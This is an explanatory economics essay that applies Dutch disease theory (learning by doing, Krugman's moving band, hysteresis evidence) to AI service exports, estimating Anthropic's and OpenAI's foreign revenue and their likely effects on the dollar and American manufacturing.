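Britain around 1980 is the best-known case in which nobody could cleanly separate the effect of oil from that of economic policy. North Sea production grew quickly in the late 1970s, and the oil price then rose sharply after the Iranian revolution, just as Britain was about to become a net exporter. In May 1979 voters elected Margaret Thatcher's government, which was determined to bring down inflation, and in November the Bank of England's lending rate reached 17%. The pound rose from about $2 at the start of 1979 to more than $2.40 in the autumn of 1980, and manufacturing output fell by more than a tenth in two years.

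Oil and high interest rates could each have raised the pound. Investors had reason to buy the currency of a country that gained from high oil prices, and they could also earn more on deposits in London. Corden considered the two together in a 1981 paper on the exchange rate, monetary policy and North Sea oil.

Later events suggest that oil was only part of the cause. Unemployment roughly doubled between 1979 and 1982, whereas in the basic model workers who leave factories find jobs in services. By early 1985 the pound was worth little more than $1, although Britain was producing more oil than in 1980. Neither fact is conclusive, because an oil boom can cause unemployment if wages are slow to adjust, and in 1985 the dollar was exceptionally strong against all major currencies.

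A cause that affects both the resource industry and manufacturing can also hide Dutch disease. A strong world economy, for example, raises both the price of oil and the demand for manufactured goods. So although manufacturing in Bjørnland and Thorsrud's data grew faster in both Norway and Australia when commodity prices were rising, this doesn't show that higher oil prices help manufacturing. A country might also turn to mining because its factories are already failing, in which case mining didn't cause the decline.

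Researchers therefore look for changes in resource income that are unrelated to the rest of the economy. Harding and Venables used world prices, which a single exporter can rarely influence. In the 36 countries with suitable data, they estimated a loss of 71 cents per dollar this way, compared with 65 cents using the ordinary method. Failing factories are therefore unlikely to explain much of their result. Allcott and Keniston used geology, and checked that counties with more oil had not already been growing differently between 1969 and 1972, before prices rose.

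Bjørnland and Thorsrud had to rely more on assumptions. They assumed that the rest of the economy can't affect the resource industry within the same quarter. If a domestic change, such as an interest rate cut, raised oil production and construction in the same quarter, they would attribute both increases to the oil industry. This could make the spillovers look larger than they were.

### What to expect from another boom

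For a country with its own currency, a reasonable estimate is that each additional dollar of booming exports reduces other exports by 30 to 90 cents, compared with what they would have been without the boom. The low end fits countries that save much of the money abroad or bring in many workers, and the high end fits richer countries with a lot of mobile manufacturing. More than half of the loss would probably fall on manufacturers, though suppliers to the booming industry could still grow.

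The percentages behind these estimates don't apply when the booming industry is still small. If a country's other exports were 50 times as large as its booming exports, a fall of 0.34% for every 1% rise would mean losing $17 of other exports for each additional dollar of booming exports, which is absurd. Harding and Venables also studied only net exporters of natural resources. That excludes South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, which was a large net importer of oil in the years they used to choose their sample.

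## When does losing other export industries make a country poorer?

In the economy of 100, manufacturing shrinks by a tenth and the country is still 5% richer. Trade theory treats this as the normal case. A country gains when its workers move to whatever earns the most, and it can import the goods they used to make. Sweder van Wijnbergen's *The "Dutch Disease": A Disease After All?* (1984) gives a blunt version of this view, in which Britain should concentrate on non-traded goods and oil-based industries, and forget about manufacturing until the oil runs out. If selling its gas made a country poorer, it could leave the gas in the ground.

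Losing other export industries harms a country only if their factories are worth more to the country than to their owners. An owner closes a factory when it costs more to run than it earns. That is also the right decision for the country, unless other people lose something that the owner ignores. Economists who suspect such a loss have mostly looked for it in what people learn at work.

### Learning by doing

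Workers and managers get better at making things by making them, which economists call learning by doing. Van Wijnbergen noted that productivity grows faster in traded industries than in sheltered ones, and that the most successful developing countries since 1945 had all aggressively promoted their traded industries. If that faster growth comes from experience, a country that gives up factories also loses some of its future productivity.

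Torvik (2001), in *Learning by doing and the Dutch disease*, uses an equation that covers van Wijnbergen's case. In simpler notation, it is:

g = v × m

Here g is the yearly growth of productivity in the lagging sector, m is the share of the country's workers employed there, and v is what the growth rate would be if everyone worked there. Each firm ignores its own contribution to g when hiring, because the firm is small and most of the benefit goes to its rivals. As a result, firms in the industry where the most learning happens hire fewer people than would be best for the country.

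Suppose that 30% of workers in the economy of 100 are in manufacturing and v is 10%, so factory productivity grows by 3% a year. The boom cuts manufacturing's share of workers to 27%, and growth falls to 2.7%. If the boom lasts ten years and the workers then return, factories are permanently 2.9% less productive than they would have been without the boom.

Whether the boom makes the country poorer depends on how much of what factories learn spreads to other industries. If the discount rate is 4 percentage points above the economy's growth rate, a windfall of 5% of GDP a year for ten years is worth about 41% of one year's GDP. If only factories benefit from what they learn, the lost productivity is worth about 18% of a year's GDP, and the country still gains. If the whole economy benefits equally, as Sachs and Warner assumed in 1995, the loss is about 61%, and the country ends up poorer. The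 country breaks even if roughly half of the learning spreads.

In Torvik's own model, builders and shopkeepers also learn. A boom that moves workers into services speeds up learning there, and productivity in both services and traded industries can end up higher or lower. He doubted that traded industries were the only source of learning in every country. Norway's main exports besides oil and gas were fish and metals, while many African countries kept their factories behind import barriers, so manufacturing there was in effect non-traded.

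### Krugman's moving band

Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease*, showed how a temporary boom could drive out an industry for good. Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Technology and Trade*, explain the model. Two countries can make the same range of goods, and each good is made wherever the labour cost per unit is lower. In each industry, productivity rises with the country's own output:

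yearly increase in A = δ × Q

A is output per worker, Q is the industry's output in that country that year, and δ is the speed of learning. A country that doesn't make a good learns nothing about making it.

Suppose a country makes machine tools. Its wages are 20% higher than abroad, but its workers are 30% more productive, so it is the cheaper producer. A gas boom then raises its wages by 15% relative to the price of tradable goods. Production moves abroad, where experience raises productivity by 3% a year. After ten years the boom ends and wages return to their earlier level.

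| | Before the boom | Start of the boom | After the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home wage (foreign wage = 1) | 1.20 | 1.38 | 1.20 |
| Home output per worker | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Foreign output per worker | 100 | 100 | 134 |
| Home labour cost per unit (foreign cost = 1) | 0.92 | 1.06 | 1.24 |

The industry doesn't return, although wages are back at their old level. It would have returned after a two-year boom, but not after a three-year one. After ten years, home wages would have to fall from 120% of the foreign level to below 97% before anyone made machine tools there again. Without learning by doing, the industry would come back as soon as the boom ended.

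The same reasoning is also an argument for government intervention. If a country subsidises a few industries in which it is almost competitive, those industries gain experience and soon no longer need the money. The government can then subsidise the next few, which is the "narrow moving band" of Krugman's title. Each success raises the country's wages, and eventually the next industry costs more to capture than it is worth. Temporary support could likewise keep machine-tool makers in business during a gas boom.

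Supporting the machine-tool makers works only if the boom is temporary. If gas income lasts, wages stay high, and the government has to keep up its support indefinitely or until the machine-tool makers' productivity catches up with wages. The government also has to know which industries still have much to learn. According to Grossman and Helpman, the economist Alwyn Young pointed to evidence that people learn less and less from repeating the same manufacturing process. A country may therefore lose little if it gives up a mature industry, but much more if it misses out on a new one.

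### Do lost industries come back?

The strong dollar of the 1980s was an early test of whether a strong currency does lasting damage. In *Long-Run Effects of the Strong Dollar* (1988), Krugman estimated that the dollar averaged 31% above a sustainable level from 1981 to 1986. Yet he found surprisingly little sign that capital had left the industries that compete with foreigners, and no solid evidence that American firms had lost distribution networks or customers for good. Paying for the additional foreign debt would cost only about 0.25% of national income a year.

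*Relative Prices and Hysteresis* (Campbell, 2020) used decades more data and found more lasting effects. It compared 360 American manufacturing industries across two periods when the dollar was strong, the 1980s and the late 1990s to early 2000s. Both times, the industries most exposed to trade lost employment, output and productivity relative to the others, and the losses persisted after the dollar fell.

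Canada's experience is closer to Dutch disease. From 1998 to 2003, when the Canadian dollar was cheap, manufacturing employment rose in Canada while it fell in the United States. Then the price of oil rose, the American dollar fell, and the Canadian dollar climbed sharply. Canadian manufacturing employment collapsed, mostly in industries exposed to trade.

Krugman was writing only about three years after the dollar's peak, so Campbell's evidence on persistence deserves more weight. But Campbell compares industries with one another, and finds that the exposed ones stayed smaller. This fits the machine-tool example, but it doesn't show that the country as a whole became poorer, because the same thing would happen if workers had moved to equally productive jobs elsewhere.

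### Growth after a currency rises

If Dutch disease does lasting harm, it should slow economic growth. Magud and Sosa (2010), in *When and Why Worry About Real Exchange Rate Appreciation?*, reviewed more than 60 papers and found no evidence that Dutch disease slows growth. The papers did support the earlier steps in the theory, in which the real exchange rate rises and manufacturing output falls.

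This is less reassuring than it sounds. *Why worry about real exchange rates*, Magud and Sosa's VoxEU summary for a wider audience, adds that most of these papers never examined long-term growth, and that researchers had generally not tried to show directly that knowledge spreads from traded industries to others. The harm is therefore unproven, but few studies have tested for it directly.

Magud and Sosa did find that growth suffers when a currency is overvalued, meaning higher than the economy's long-run prospects justify, or when it swings widely. Goncalves and Rodrigues (2017), in *Exchange Rate Misalignment and Growth*, question whether such misalignment matters for growth. A currency would be overvalued if it rose because investors expected AI profits that never arrived, but not if it rose because the country had become permanently richer.

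The evidence that manufacturing is a special source of learning is also thin. *In Search of Scale Effects in Trade and Growth* (Backus, Kehoe and Kehoe, 1991) found some sign that growth was related to the total size of a country's manufacturing, as learning by doing implies, but fast growth can also cause manufacturing to expand. In the United States, factory output per hour rose quickly in the 1990s and early 2000s but hardly at all in the decade after 2010. American manufacturing may still spread knowledge to other industries, but its own productivity no longer seems to grow fast enough to support the assumption that it is a special source of learning.

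### If the booming sector is the better teacher

Van Wijnbergen and Krugman assumed that the booming sector generates no know-how. This is reasonable for a gas field that foreign engineers drill and a few technicians run. Grossman and Helpman describe the opposite case, in which one industry generates all the know-how and every other industry benefits. Countries with a natural advantage in that industry grow faster. A country that gets better at something else may grow more slowly, and can even end up worse off, because workers leave the industry that generates the know-how.

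If firms learn faster in AI than in manufacturing, protecting factories by holding back AI would make the country poorer. An AI export boom could still shrink other export industries, but the country would gain both the income and the faster learning.

Bjørnland, Thorsrud and Torvik (2018), in *Dutch Disease Dynamics Reconsidered*, built a model of this kind for oil. They added a sector that supplies services to oil companies, learns from the work, and passes some of the know-how on. In simplified form, and leaving out what service workers contribute, the growth of productivity in the lagging sector becomes:

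g = v × m + d × q × l

Here l is the share of workers in oil services, q is how fast they learn, and d is the fraction of this learning that reaches other industries. When companies extract more oil, m falls but l rises, so g can rise or fall. In the model, extra learning during the boom permanently raises the level of income, but growth eventually returns to its old rate. A higher oil price doesn't have this benefit, because it gives the suppliers no extra work to learn from.

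They then tested this on 33 Norwegian industries from 1985 to 2016. In line with Bjørnland and Thorsrud's earlier study, productivity rose in nearly all of them after an increase in oil activity, but not after a rise in the oil price. They also note that Norway's GDP per person rose from 65% of Sweden's in 1969, when Norway found oil, to almost 150% by 2014. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Norway's GDP includes the value of the oil itself.

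The American shale boom is also cited as a case in which oil did not crowd out manufacturing. But Baldwin argues that the boom made American factories less competitive, and that the trade balance in manufactured goods worsened as the balance in energy improved. Both views could be right if some factories learned from the oil industry while others lost sales to imports.

The equation gives a rough estimate of how much AI workers must add to factory productivity to make up for lost factory jobs. In the economy of 100, factories lose 3% of the country's workers. If AI firms employ an additional 1%, each new AI worker must add three times as much to factory productivity as a factory worker does, or that productivity will grow more slowly than before. That seems possible if the new workers build a tool that every factory can use. It is much less likely if an AI company's foreign income rises only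 because it charges more for the same model, which would be similar to a rise in the oil price.

### Who gets the learning

Much of what AI companies learn may stay inside them. Norway's suppliers learned to work in deep water partly because the government insisted that Norwegians take part in an industry that foreign companies had dominated. AI companies have no similar obligation to share their methods. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia of MIT in which doing a task produces data that helps to automate similar tasks. This is learning by doing, but a company can keep the benefit to itself by not sharing the data.

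The learning could also spread abroad as easily as at home. If a carmaker in Germany can subscribe to an American model on the same terms as one in Ohio, both become more productive. The Ohio carmaker gains no advantage over its German rival, and it still pays higher wages because of the AI boom. But the United States is richer, since its workers produce more and foreigners pay for the model. So AI's benefits to other industries could make the country better off even if its other exporters still shrink.

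Easy copying could also help exporters later. The machine-tool industry in Krugman's model can't return because foreign producers have ten years of experience that nobody at home has. If AI models made this know-how available everywhere, the industry could come back once wages fell. But much of the know-how in a factory is hard to write down, and companies have good reason to keep the rest out of anyone else's training data.

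American AI spending is already bringing some manufacturers business, as oil did in Norway. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that orders at GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, had risen 71% from a year earlier, and that Caterpillar's sales for power generation were up 48%. But this demand comes from building data centres in the US, and could fade even if exports of AI services kept growing.

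No broad gain in productivity was visible by early 2026. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. American output per hour grew by about 2.5% over the year to the first quarter. But total factor productivity, which measures how much the economy gets out of its workers and equipment together, grew by only 0.07% after adjusting for how hard firms were using them. A single year's figure is noisy, and new technologies often take years to pay off. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, expects AI to raise productivity over time but is uncertain how much and when.

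### Busts, displaced workers and security

A boom can also end. Gas fields usually run down over decades, but a technical lead can disappear as soon as a rival releases something as good. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that the AI boom can't last, citing a growing price war, cash shortages at AI companies and disappointing productivity gains.

A bust alone need not leave a country poorer than if it had never had the boom, because the currency falls, labour becomes cheaper relative to tradable goods, and other exporters expand again. The country does end up poorer if the boom lasted long enough to drive out industries that can't return, or if people borrowed against income that never came. Governments can't easily tell whether a boom is temporary or permanent. Magud and Sosa warn that resisting a permanent rise in the currency delays a desirable and unavoidable change, while treating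 a temporary rise as permanent can reduce growth. Because an AI lead may be short, the second mistake is a greater danger with AI than with gas.

In Corden and Neary's model, workers change jobs at no cost. In practice, factory workers may have to move house, retrain or accept lower pay, and towns that depend on a factory lose shops and tax revenue when it closes. In the economy of 100, one factory worker in ten has to change jobs. If each spent a full year out of work, the country would lose about 3% of one year's GDP, compared with a windfall of 5% every year. The total cost is therefore modest, but it falls on people who may receive none of the windfall. AI could make it harder for them to find new work, because it may also replace the service jobs they move into in the model. But if it did, wages would rise less and fewer factories would have to close.

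National security can be a reason to keep some factories even if losing them wouldn't slow growth. Harrell, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2026, argues that a nation must be able to produce what it needs to defend itself. The market price of ships leaves out the value of having a shipyard in case of war, so a private owner has little reason to keep one open for that purpose. Exporting AI services doesn't remove this need, since an army with excellent AI still needs ammunition and spare parts. But the argument covers only particular plants and supplies, not exporters of furniture or toys, and a government could stockpile some of those supplies or buy them from allies.

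## Do AI services behave like natural gas as an export?

A rich gas field costs little to run, so most of what a foreign customer pays for the gas is rent. AI costs much more to supply. Most of what a customer pays goes to suppliers and staff, and the company that built the model may make no profit.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October and November 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Readers can use these accounts to trace where a dollar goes after an insurer in Frankfurt pays it for Claude.

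Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put the company's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing, both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. That is 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter.

| Cents per dollar of Anthropic's revenue | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
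|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | 48 | 58 |
| Staff, sales and all other costs | 44 | 45 |
| Operating profit | 8 | −3 |

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company attributed the loss to two expenses. It rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs significantly more than ordering it years ahead, and it booked a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, it would again have made an operating profit of about 8 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI is further from a profit. The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, so OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it received.

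Much of the 58 cents goes to cloud companies. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's two largest suppliers of computing, and both also own part of it and resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The cloud companies in turn pay for servers, electricity, buildings and staff. The accounts don't show that split, so estimating how much money goes abroad requires some assumptions. If half of the computing cost pays for equipment, and the equipment's price is split evenly between American designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers abroad, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, then about 15 cents of the customer's dollar leave the United States.

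The 45 cents of other costs mostly stay in the country. Part of this is commission for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. When a customer buys Claude through one of them, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the reseller's share as a selling cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Another part is pay, including the $2.2 billion in shares that Anthropic gave its roughly 5,300 employees in the first half of 2026. That is about $415,000 each for six months and 13 cents per dollar of revenue.

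Some of the owners are foreign. Sacra lists Singapore's GIC and Temasek, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX among Anthropic's investors. Suppose chip designers and cloud companies together make 25 cents of profit from the insurer's dollar, and foreigners own a fifth of their shares. Another 5 cents then belong to people abroad, and about 80 cents become American income.

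Much less than 80 cents is additional income, though. An electrician who wires a data centre would otherwise have been paid to wire something else, and a power station could have sold its electricity to a foundry. Only the rent makes the country richer. If all of the chip designers' and cloud companies' profit is rent, Americans get 20 cents of it after the foreign shareholders' part, or up to 33 cents if the employees' shares also count as pay beyond what other employers would offer. Rent was 80 cents of each dollar in the earlier gas example, so the spending effect of an AI dollar is less than half that of a gas dollar. The resource movement effect may be larger, because the rest of the money pays for power and workers that other industries could have used.

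These are averages, and an additional customer such as the Frankfurt insurer may be more profitable, because Anthropic only has to pay to run a model it has already trained. If the company eventually keeps 20% of sales as profit, the margin Hausmann and Velasco assume, the federal government can take about 4 cents of each dollar of sales at its usual 21% rate. Shareholders get the other 16 cents, of which about 3 belong to foreigners. But the profit may not reach households soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company plans no dividends, so shareholders can spend their gains only by selling or borrowing against their shares. Anthropic has also signed about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and expects to pay half of that before 2031.

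### What the trade statistics record

If the insurer pays Anthropic directly in California, the United States exports a dollar of services. Statisticians would normally count a subscription as a computer service, and a licence to copy and distribute the software as a charge for the use of intellectual property. The St. Louis Fed's *A Look at U.S. Services Export Trends* (2025) puts American exports of computer and information services at $91 billion in 2024, and charges for the use of intellectual property at $170 billion. Both categories include much besides AI, such as ordinary software and film rights.

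In practice, the insurer is likely to have a contract with a subsidiary in Ireland, since both Anthropic and OpenAI serve European business customers from there. The statistics then depend on how the company has divided its business between the two countries. The figures in this table are invented:

| How a company earns $1 from a customer in Frankfurt | American services exports | American investment income | Stays in Ireland |
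|---|---|---|---|
| The American parent sells directly | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| An Irish subsidiary sells, and pays the parent to use the model | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| An Irish subsidiary sells and owns the rights to the model, but buys computing from the parent | $0.50 | $0.35 | $0.15 |

In the last case, half of the dollar isn't counted as an American export. If the subsidiary also rented its computing in Europe, American exports would be zero. The subsidiary's profit after Irish tax still enters the American current account, because statisticians treat it as the parent's investment income even if the subsidiary keeps the money. An AI boom can therefore appear in a country's current account but not in its trade balance. Companies have a reason to hold intellectual property where taxes are low. Irish GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinationals moved such assets there.

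Resellers also make the figures harder to interpret. About 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 came through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese newswire item on the company's filing. When a German firm buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon is the exporter, and its payment to Anthropic is a transaction between two American companies.

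Dutch disease depends less on how statisticians label the money than on whether Americans spend it. Profit that stays in Ireland is not spent on American services such as restaurant meals, but it can make the parent company's shares more valuable, and shareholders may spend more because they feel richer.

### How large the exports are

The same newswire item reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. Usage is a poor guide to foreign revenue. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was abroad in September 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025), but many of those users pay little or nothing, and most of the revenue comes from businesses that pay by volume.

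If a third of Anthropic's revenue still came from abroad in the third quarter of 2026, the company was earning about $23 billion a year from other countries. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in that quarter. If a third of that was also foreign, the two companies together were earning about $36 billion a year abroad. If the share was half for both, they were earning about $54 billion. These estimates leave out other companies' AI services, such as Google's and Microsoft's own, which are hard to separate from the rest of those companies' business.

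Meunier's figures imply that American GDP is about $30 trillion, so $36 billion is 0.12% of GDP. It is also a little over 1% of American exports of goods and services, which were $3.1 trillion in 2024. The trade deficit in July was $88.6 billion, according to BEA's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026), and at that rate $36 billion would have covered about twelve days of it.

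The best-known gas and oil booms were far larger. Norway's oil and gas exports came to about a third of GDP in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine sent gas prices to record levels. The table shows how much AI revenue from abroad the United States, or a small economy with a GDP of $500 billion, would need to match these booms.

| To match | United States | Country with a GDP of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
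| The windfall in the economy of 100 (5% of GDP) | $1.5 trillion a year | $25 billion a year |
| Dutch state gas revenue in 1982 (6.1%) | $1.8 trillion a year | $31 billion a year |
| Norwegian oil and gas exports in 2022 (about 33%) | $10 trillion a year | $167 billion a year |

To match the Dutch figure, the United States would need its foreign revenue from AI to grow about fifty-fold. That would take two and a half years if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's did between the second and third quarters of 2026, or between five and six years if it doubled every year. To match Norway, foreign revenue from AI would have to be more than three times the value of all current US exports.

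Even these figures overstate AI's resemblance to gas, because the Dutch state's gas revenue was nearly all rent. At a profit margin of 20%, AI companies would need about $9 trillion of foreign sales to earn rent worth 6.1% of American GDP. The $2.4 trillion in Hausmann and Velasco's forecast would yield $480 billion of profit, or 1.6% of today's GDP. Chip designers and cloud companies would earn additional rent.

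A small country could reach the threshold much sooner. Anthropic's foreign revenue alone would be about 4.5% of a $500 billion economy, close to the windfall in the economy of 100. But a small country would probably have to rent much of its computing abroad. If 58 cents of each dollar went to foreign data centres, its AI companies would need about $60 billion of sales to have $25 billion left after paying them.

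In past resource booms, each dollar of booming exports is estimated to have reduced other exports by 30 to 90 cents. At that rate, America's $36 billion of AI exports would reduce its other exports by $11 billion to $32 billion. That is at most about 1% of those exports, a loss that would be hard to distinguish from the effects of tariffs, interest rates and foreign demand. The estimate may also be too high for AI, because it comes from countries that depend on oil and copper, whose exports contain more rent per dollar.

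### A lead instead of a deposit

The owner of a gas field can wait to sell the gas. If the Netherlands had left its gas in the ground in 1970, it could have sold that gas ten years later at a much higher price. But an AI company that holds back a model for a year can expect to sell it for less, because rivals will probably have something as good by then. The company has to keep spending on new models to stay ahead.

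In late 2026, the best closed models had only a short lead over the best models that anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). An American company that stopped improving its models could therefore lose much of its pricing power within a year.

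Customers respond to changes in quality. Mowshowitz connects Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. Anthropic estimates that price cuts also lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026. Many have also built Claude into their own software, so a rival model that scores equally well on tests doesn't immediately win their business.

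The effect of competition on American AI exports depends on where the rival is. If a German company switches from Claude to an OpenAI model, the United States keeps the sale, perhaps at a lower price. If the company instead downloads Kimi, a Chinese model, and runs it on its own servers, the United States loses the sale and China may earn nothing either. Gas exporters also face competition, but a model can be copied, unlike a gas field. Competition from downloadable models can therefore destroy AI rent instead of moving it to another exporter.

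Falling prices also limit the windfall. Economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada valued the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI's summary of their paper. They found that the sector's quality-adjusted output was growing by roughly 2,600% a year. Revenue grew far more slowly, because the price of any given level of ability fell almost as fast as output rose. Customers abroad get much of the benefit of such a boom, whereas Corden and Neary's energy exporter keeps the full value of any extra output.

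Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research. If one company did this long before the others, its lead could grow, and AI rent would last longer than the three-month gap suggests. If several did it at about the same time, competition between them would pass most of the benefit to customers.

The AI industry, like the gas industry, employs few people directly. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was almost $13 million per employee, based on its mid-year headcount. Other exporters are therefore unlikely to lose many workers to AI companies themselves.

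### An input for other industries

Gas is also an input, and cheap gas helped some Dutch factories, such as chemical plants. But when the world price of gas rises, those factories' costs rise too. AI exports have grown while the price of AI has fallen, so American exporters have been getting a cheaper input during the boom.

Suppose that during the boom in the economy of 100, AI also makes each factory worker more productive, and people always spend 60% of their income on non-traded goods. An 8.3% rise in productivity would bring manufacturing output from 27 back to 30, although factories would employ about 8% fewer workers than before the boom. The productivity gain needed is proportional to the windfall, so for AI exports worth 0.12% of GDP, a gain of 0.2% would be enough.

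It is doubtful that factories will gain that much more than their foreign rivals. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) ranks American industries by how closely generative AI's abilities match the work people do in them. Finance, education, information and professional services come first. Manufacturing is in the lower half, above mining, construction, transport and farming. If foreign manufacturers gain as much from the same models, competition also pushes down the world price of what they all make.

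Gambacorta and colleagues also describe a simulation in which AI raises productivity across many countries. In the long run, output rises in every sector, but workers move towards construction and healthcare and away from mining and farming. Dutch disease also moves workers into non-traded work such as construction, so that shift alone would not show that AI exports had shrunk other export industries.

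Countries that buy AI benefit as well. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD paper, uses a model that includes international trade to estimate income gains across OECD and G20 economies over the next decade, and finds that the gains vary widely. Gambacorta and colleagues note that importers may gain from lower prices. If cheap AI makes foreign customers richer, they can buy more American aircraft and machinery, which would offset part of the loss to other exporters.

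### Could AI lower the real exchange rate?

*The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), finds that AI would slightly weaken the dollar in real terms. Their explanation reverses the Balassa–Samuelson effect, in which productivity gains in factories make haircuts more expensive. If AI raises productivity more in non-traded services such as healthcare and education, those services become cheaper relative to tradable goods, and the country's price level falls relative to other countries'.

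For small changes, and if non-traded goods take up the same share of spending everywhere, the effect is roughly:

change in the real exchange rate = −n × (home gap − foreign gap)

Here n is the share of non-traded goods in spending, and each gap is the percentage rise in productivity in non-traded industries minus the rise in tradable ones. If n is 0.6 and the gap is 2 percentage points in the United States and 1 point abroad, the American real exchange rate falls by 0.6%. If every country had the same gap, the real exchange rate wouldn't change.

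Cerutti and colleagues divided each region's economy into a non-tradable sector, a tradable sector and an AI-intensive sector, which also sells on world markets. They assumed that productivity rises most in the AI-intensive sector, less in the non-tradable one and least in the tradable one. Over ten years, American productivity rises by 1.5% in their cautious scenario and 4.3% in their optimistic one. In the optimistic scenario, American output ends up about 5.5% higher, and the dollar falls most against the currencies of poorer countries, whose services gain least from AI. The current account improves moderately, because the weaker dollar raises net exports more than additional investment reduces them.

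The result depends on which industries gain most. In the model, productivity in non-traded services rises by more than the average of the two sectors that sell abroad. But the AI-intensive sector gains the most, so if it were a larger part of the economy, the dollar could rise instead. Among the industries that Gambacorta and colleagues rank highest, education is mostly non-traded, while finance and information services sell a great deal abroad. Many non-traded industries, including construction, are among those where AI can do least. Hospitals and schools may also adopt AI more slowly than banks.

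The model treats AI only as a gain in productivity. Americans earn no additional rent from foreigners for supplying the AI, so the paper leaves out the income that would cause Dutch disease. It finds an effect that works against the disease, but doesn't show that the disease can't happen. By the arithmetic used earlier for oil discoveries, export income worth 1% of GDP raises the price level by 0.7% to 1.8%. AI exports of $36 billion would then raise it by 0.1% to 0.2%, less than the 0.6% fall in the example above. The two effects would cancel out if AI exports were between $100 billion and $260 billion a year, or more if only part of each dollar is rent.

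The real exchange rate compares price levels in two countries, so it also depends on prices in the countries that buy AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy that imports AI for its formal, tradable industries, while informal workers supply non-traded services. If cheaper AI draws workers into formal jobs, informal services become scarcer and more expensive, which raises that country's real exchange rate and lowers the American one relative to it. If AI replaces formal workers, they move into informal services, which tends to make those services cheaper.

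Even with a lower real exchange rate, American manufacturing could still shrink. In the earlier example of an economy of 100 with a windfall of 5, if AI makes workers in non-traded services more productive, the effect on manufacturing depends on how people respond to lower service prices. If people always buy services and tradable goods in the same proportions, service firms can supply the larger economy with fewer additional workers. Manufacturing then keeps all its workers if productivity in services rises by 12.5%, about three times the gain for the whole American economy in the IMF paper's optimistic scenario. If people always spend the same share of their income on services, they buy more services as prices fall. Service firms then need as many workers as they would without the productivity gain, so manufacturing still shrinks by a tenth, however cheap services become.

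## Has the AI boom strengthened the dollar?

At the end of November 2026 the dollar was near a 20-month high, which several banks attributed partly to AI, though it was still weaker than in January 2025. Sales of AI services abroad, at roughly $36 billion a year, are too small to explain much of the dollar's movement. So far AI has probably supported the dollar in two other ways, by attracting foreign investors and by giving the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, a reason to raise interest rates.

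### The dollar since 2024

Economists usually judge a currency by a trade-weighted index, an average of its exchange rates in which large trading partners such as Mexico count for more. The nominal index uses only market exchange rates, while the real index measures the real exchange rate. The figures below come from the Federal Reserve's *Nominal Broad U.S. Dollar Index* and *Real Broad Dollar Index*, and from copies in YCharts' *Trade Weighted US Dollar Index* and TrendForce's *Real US Dollar Index* (2026). The nominal values are for single days and the real ones for whole months.

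| January 2006 = 100 | Nominal | Real |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 124.8 | 117.0 |
| February 2025 | 128.4 | 121.6 |
| February 2026 | 118.2 | 112.5 |
| Latest | 120.7 (July 2026) | 116.4 (October 2026) |

The real index peaked at 122.4 in January 2025, its highest since the series began in 2006. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and investors expected tariffs and tax cuts that would keep American interest rates high. Over the next thirteen months the index fell 8%, mostly before July 2025. Tariffs normally strengthen a currency, because people who buy fewer foreign goods need less foreign money. But the sweeping tariffs that Trump announced in April 2025 made investors doubt American policy and growth, and many foreign owners of American assets protected themselves against a weaker dollar by selling dollars in advance. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates late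 that year.

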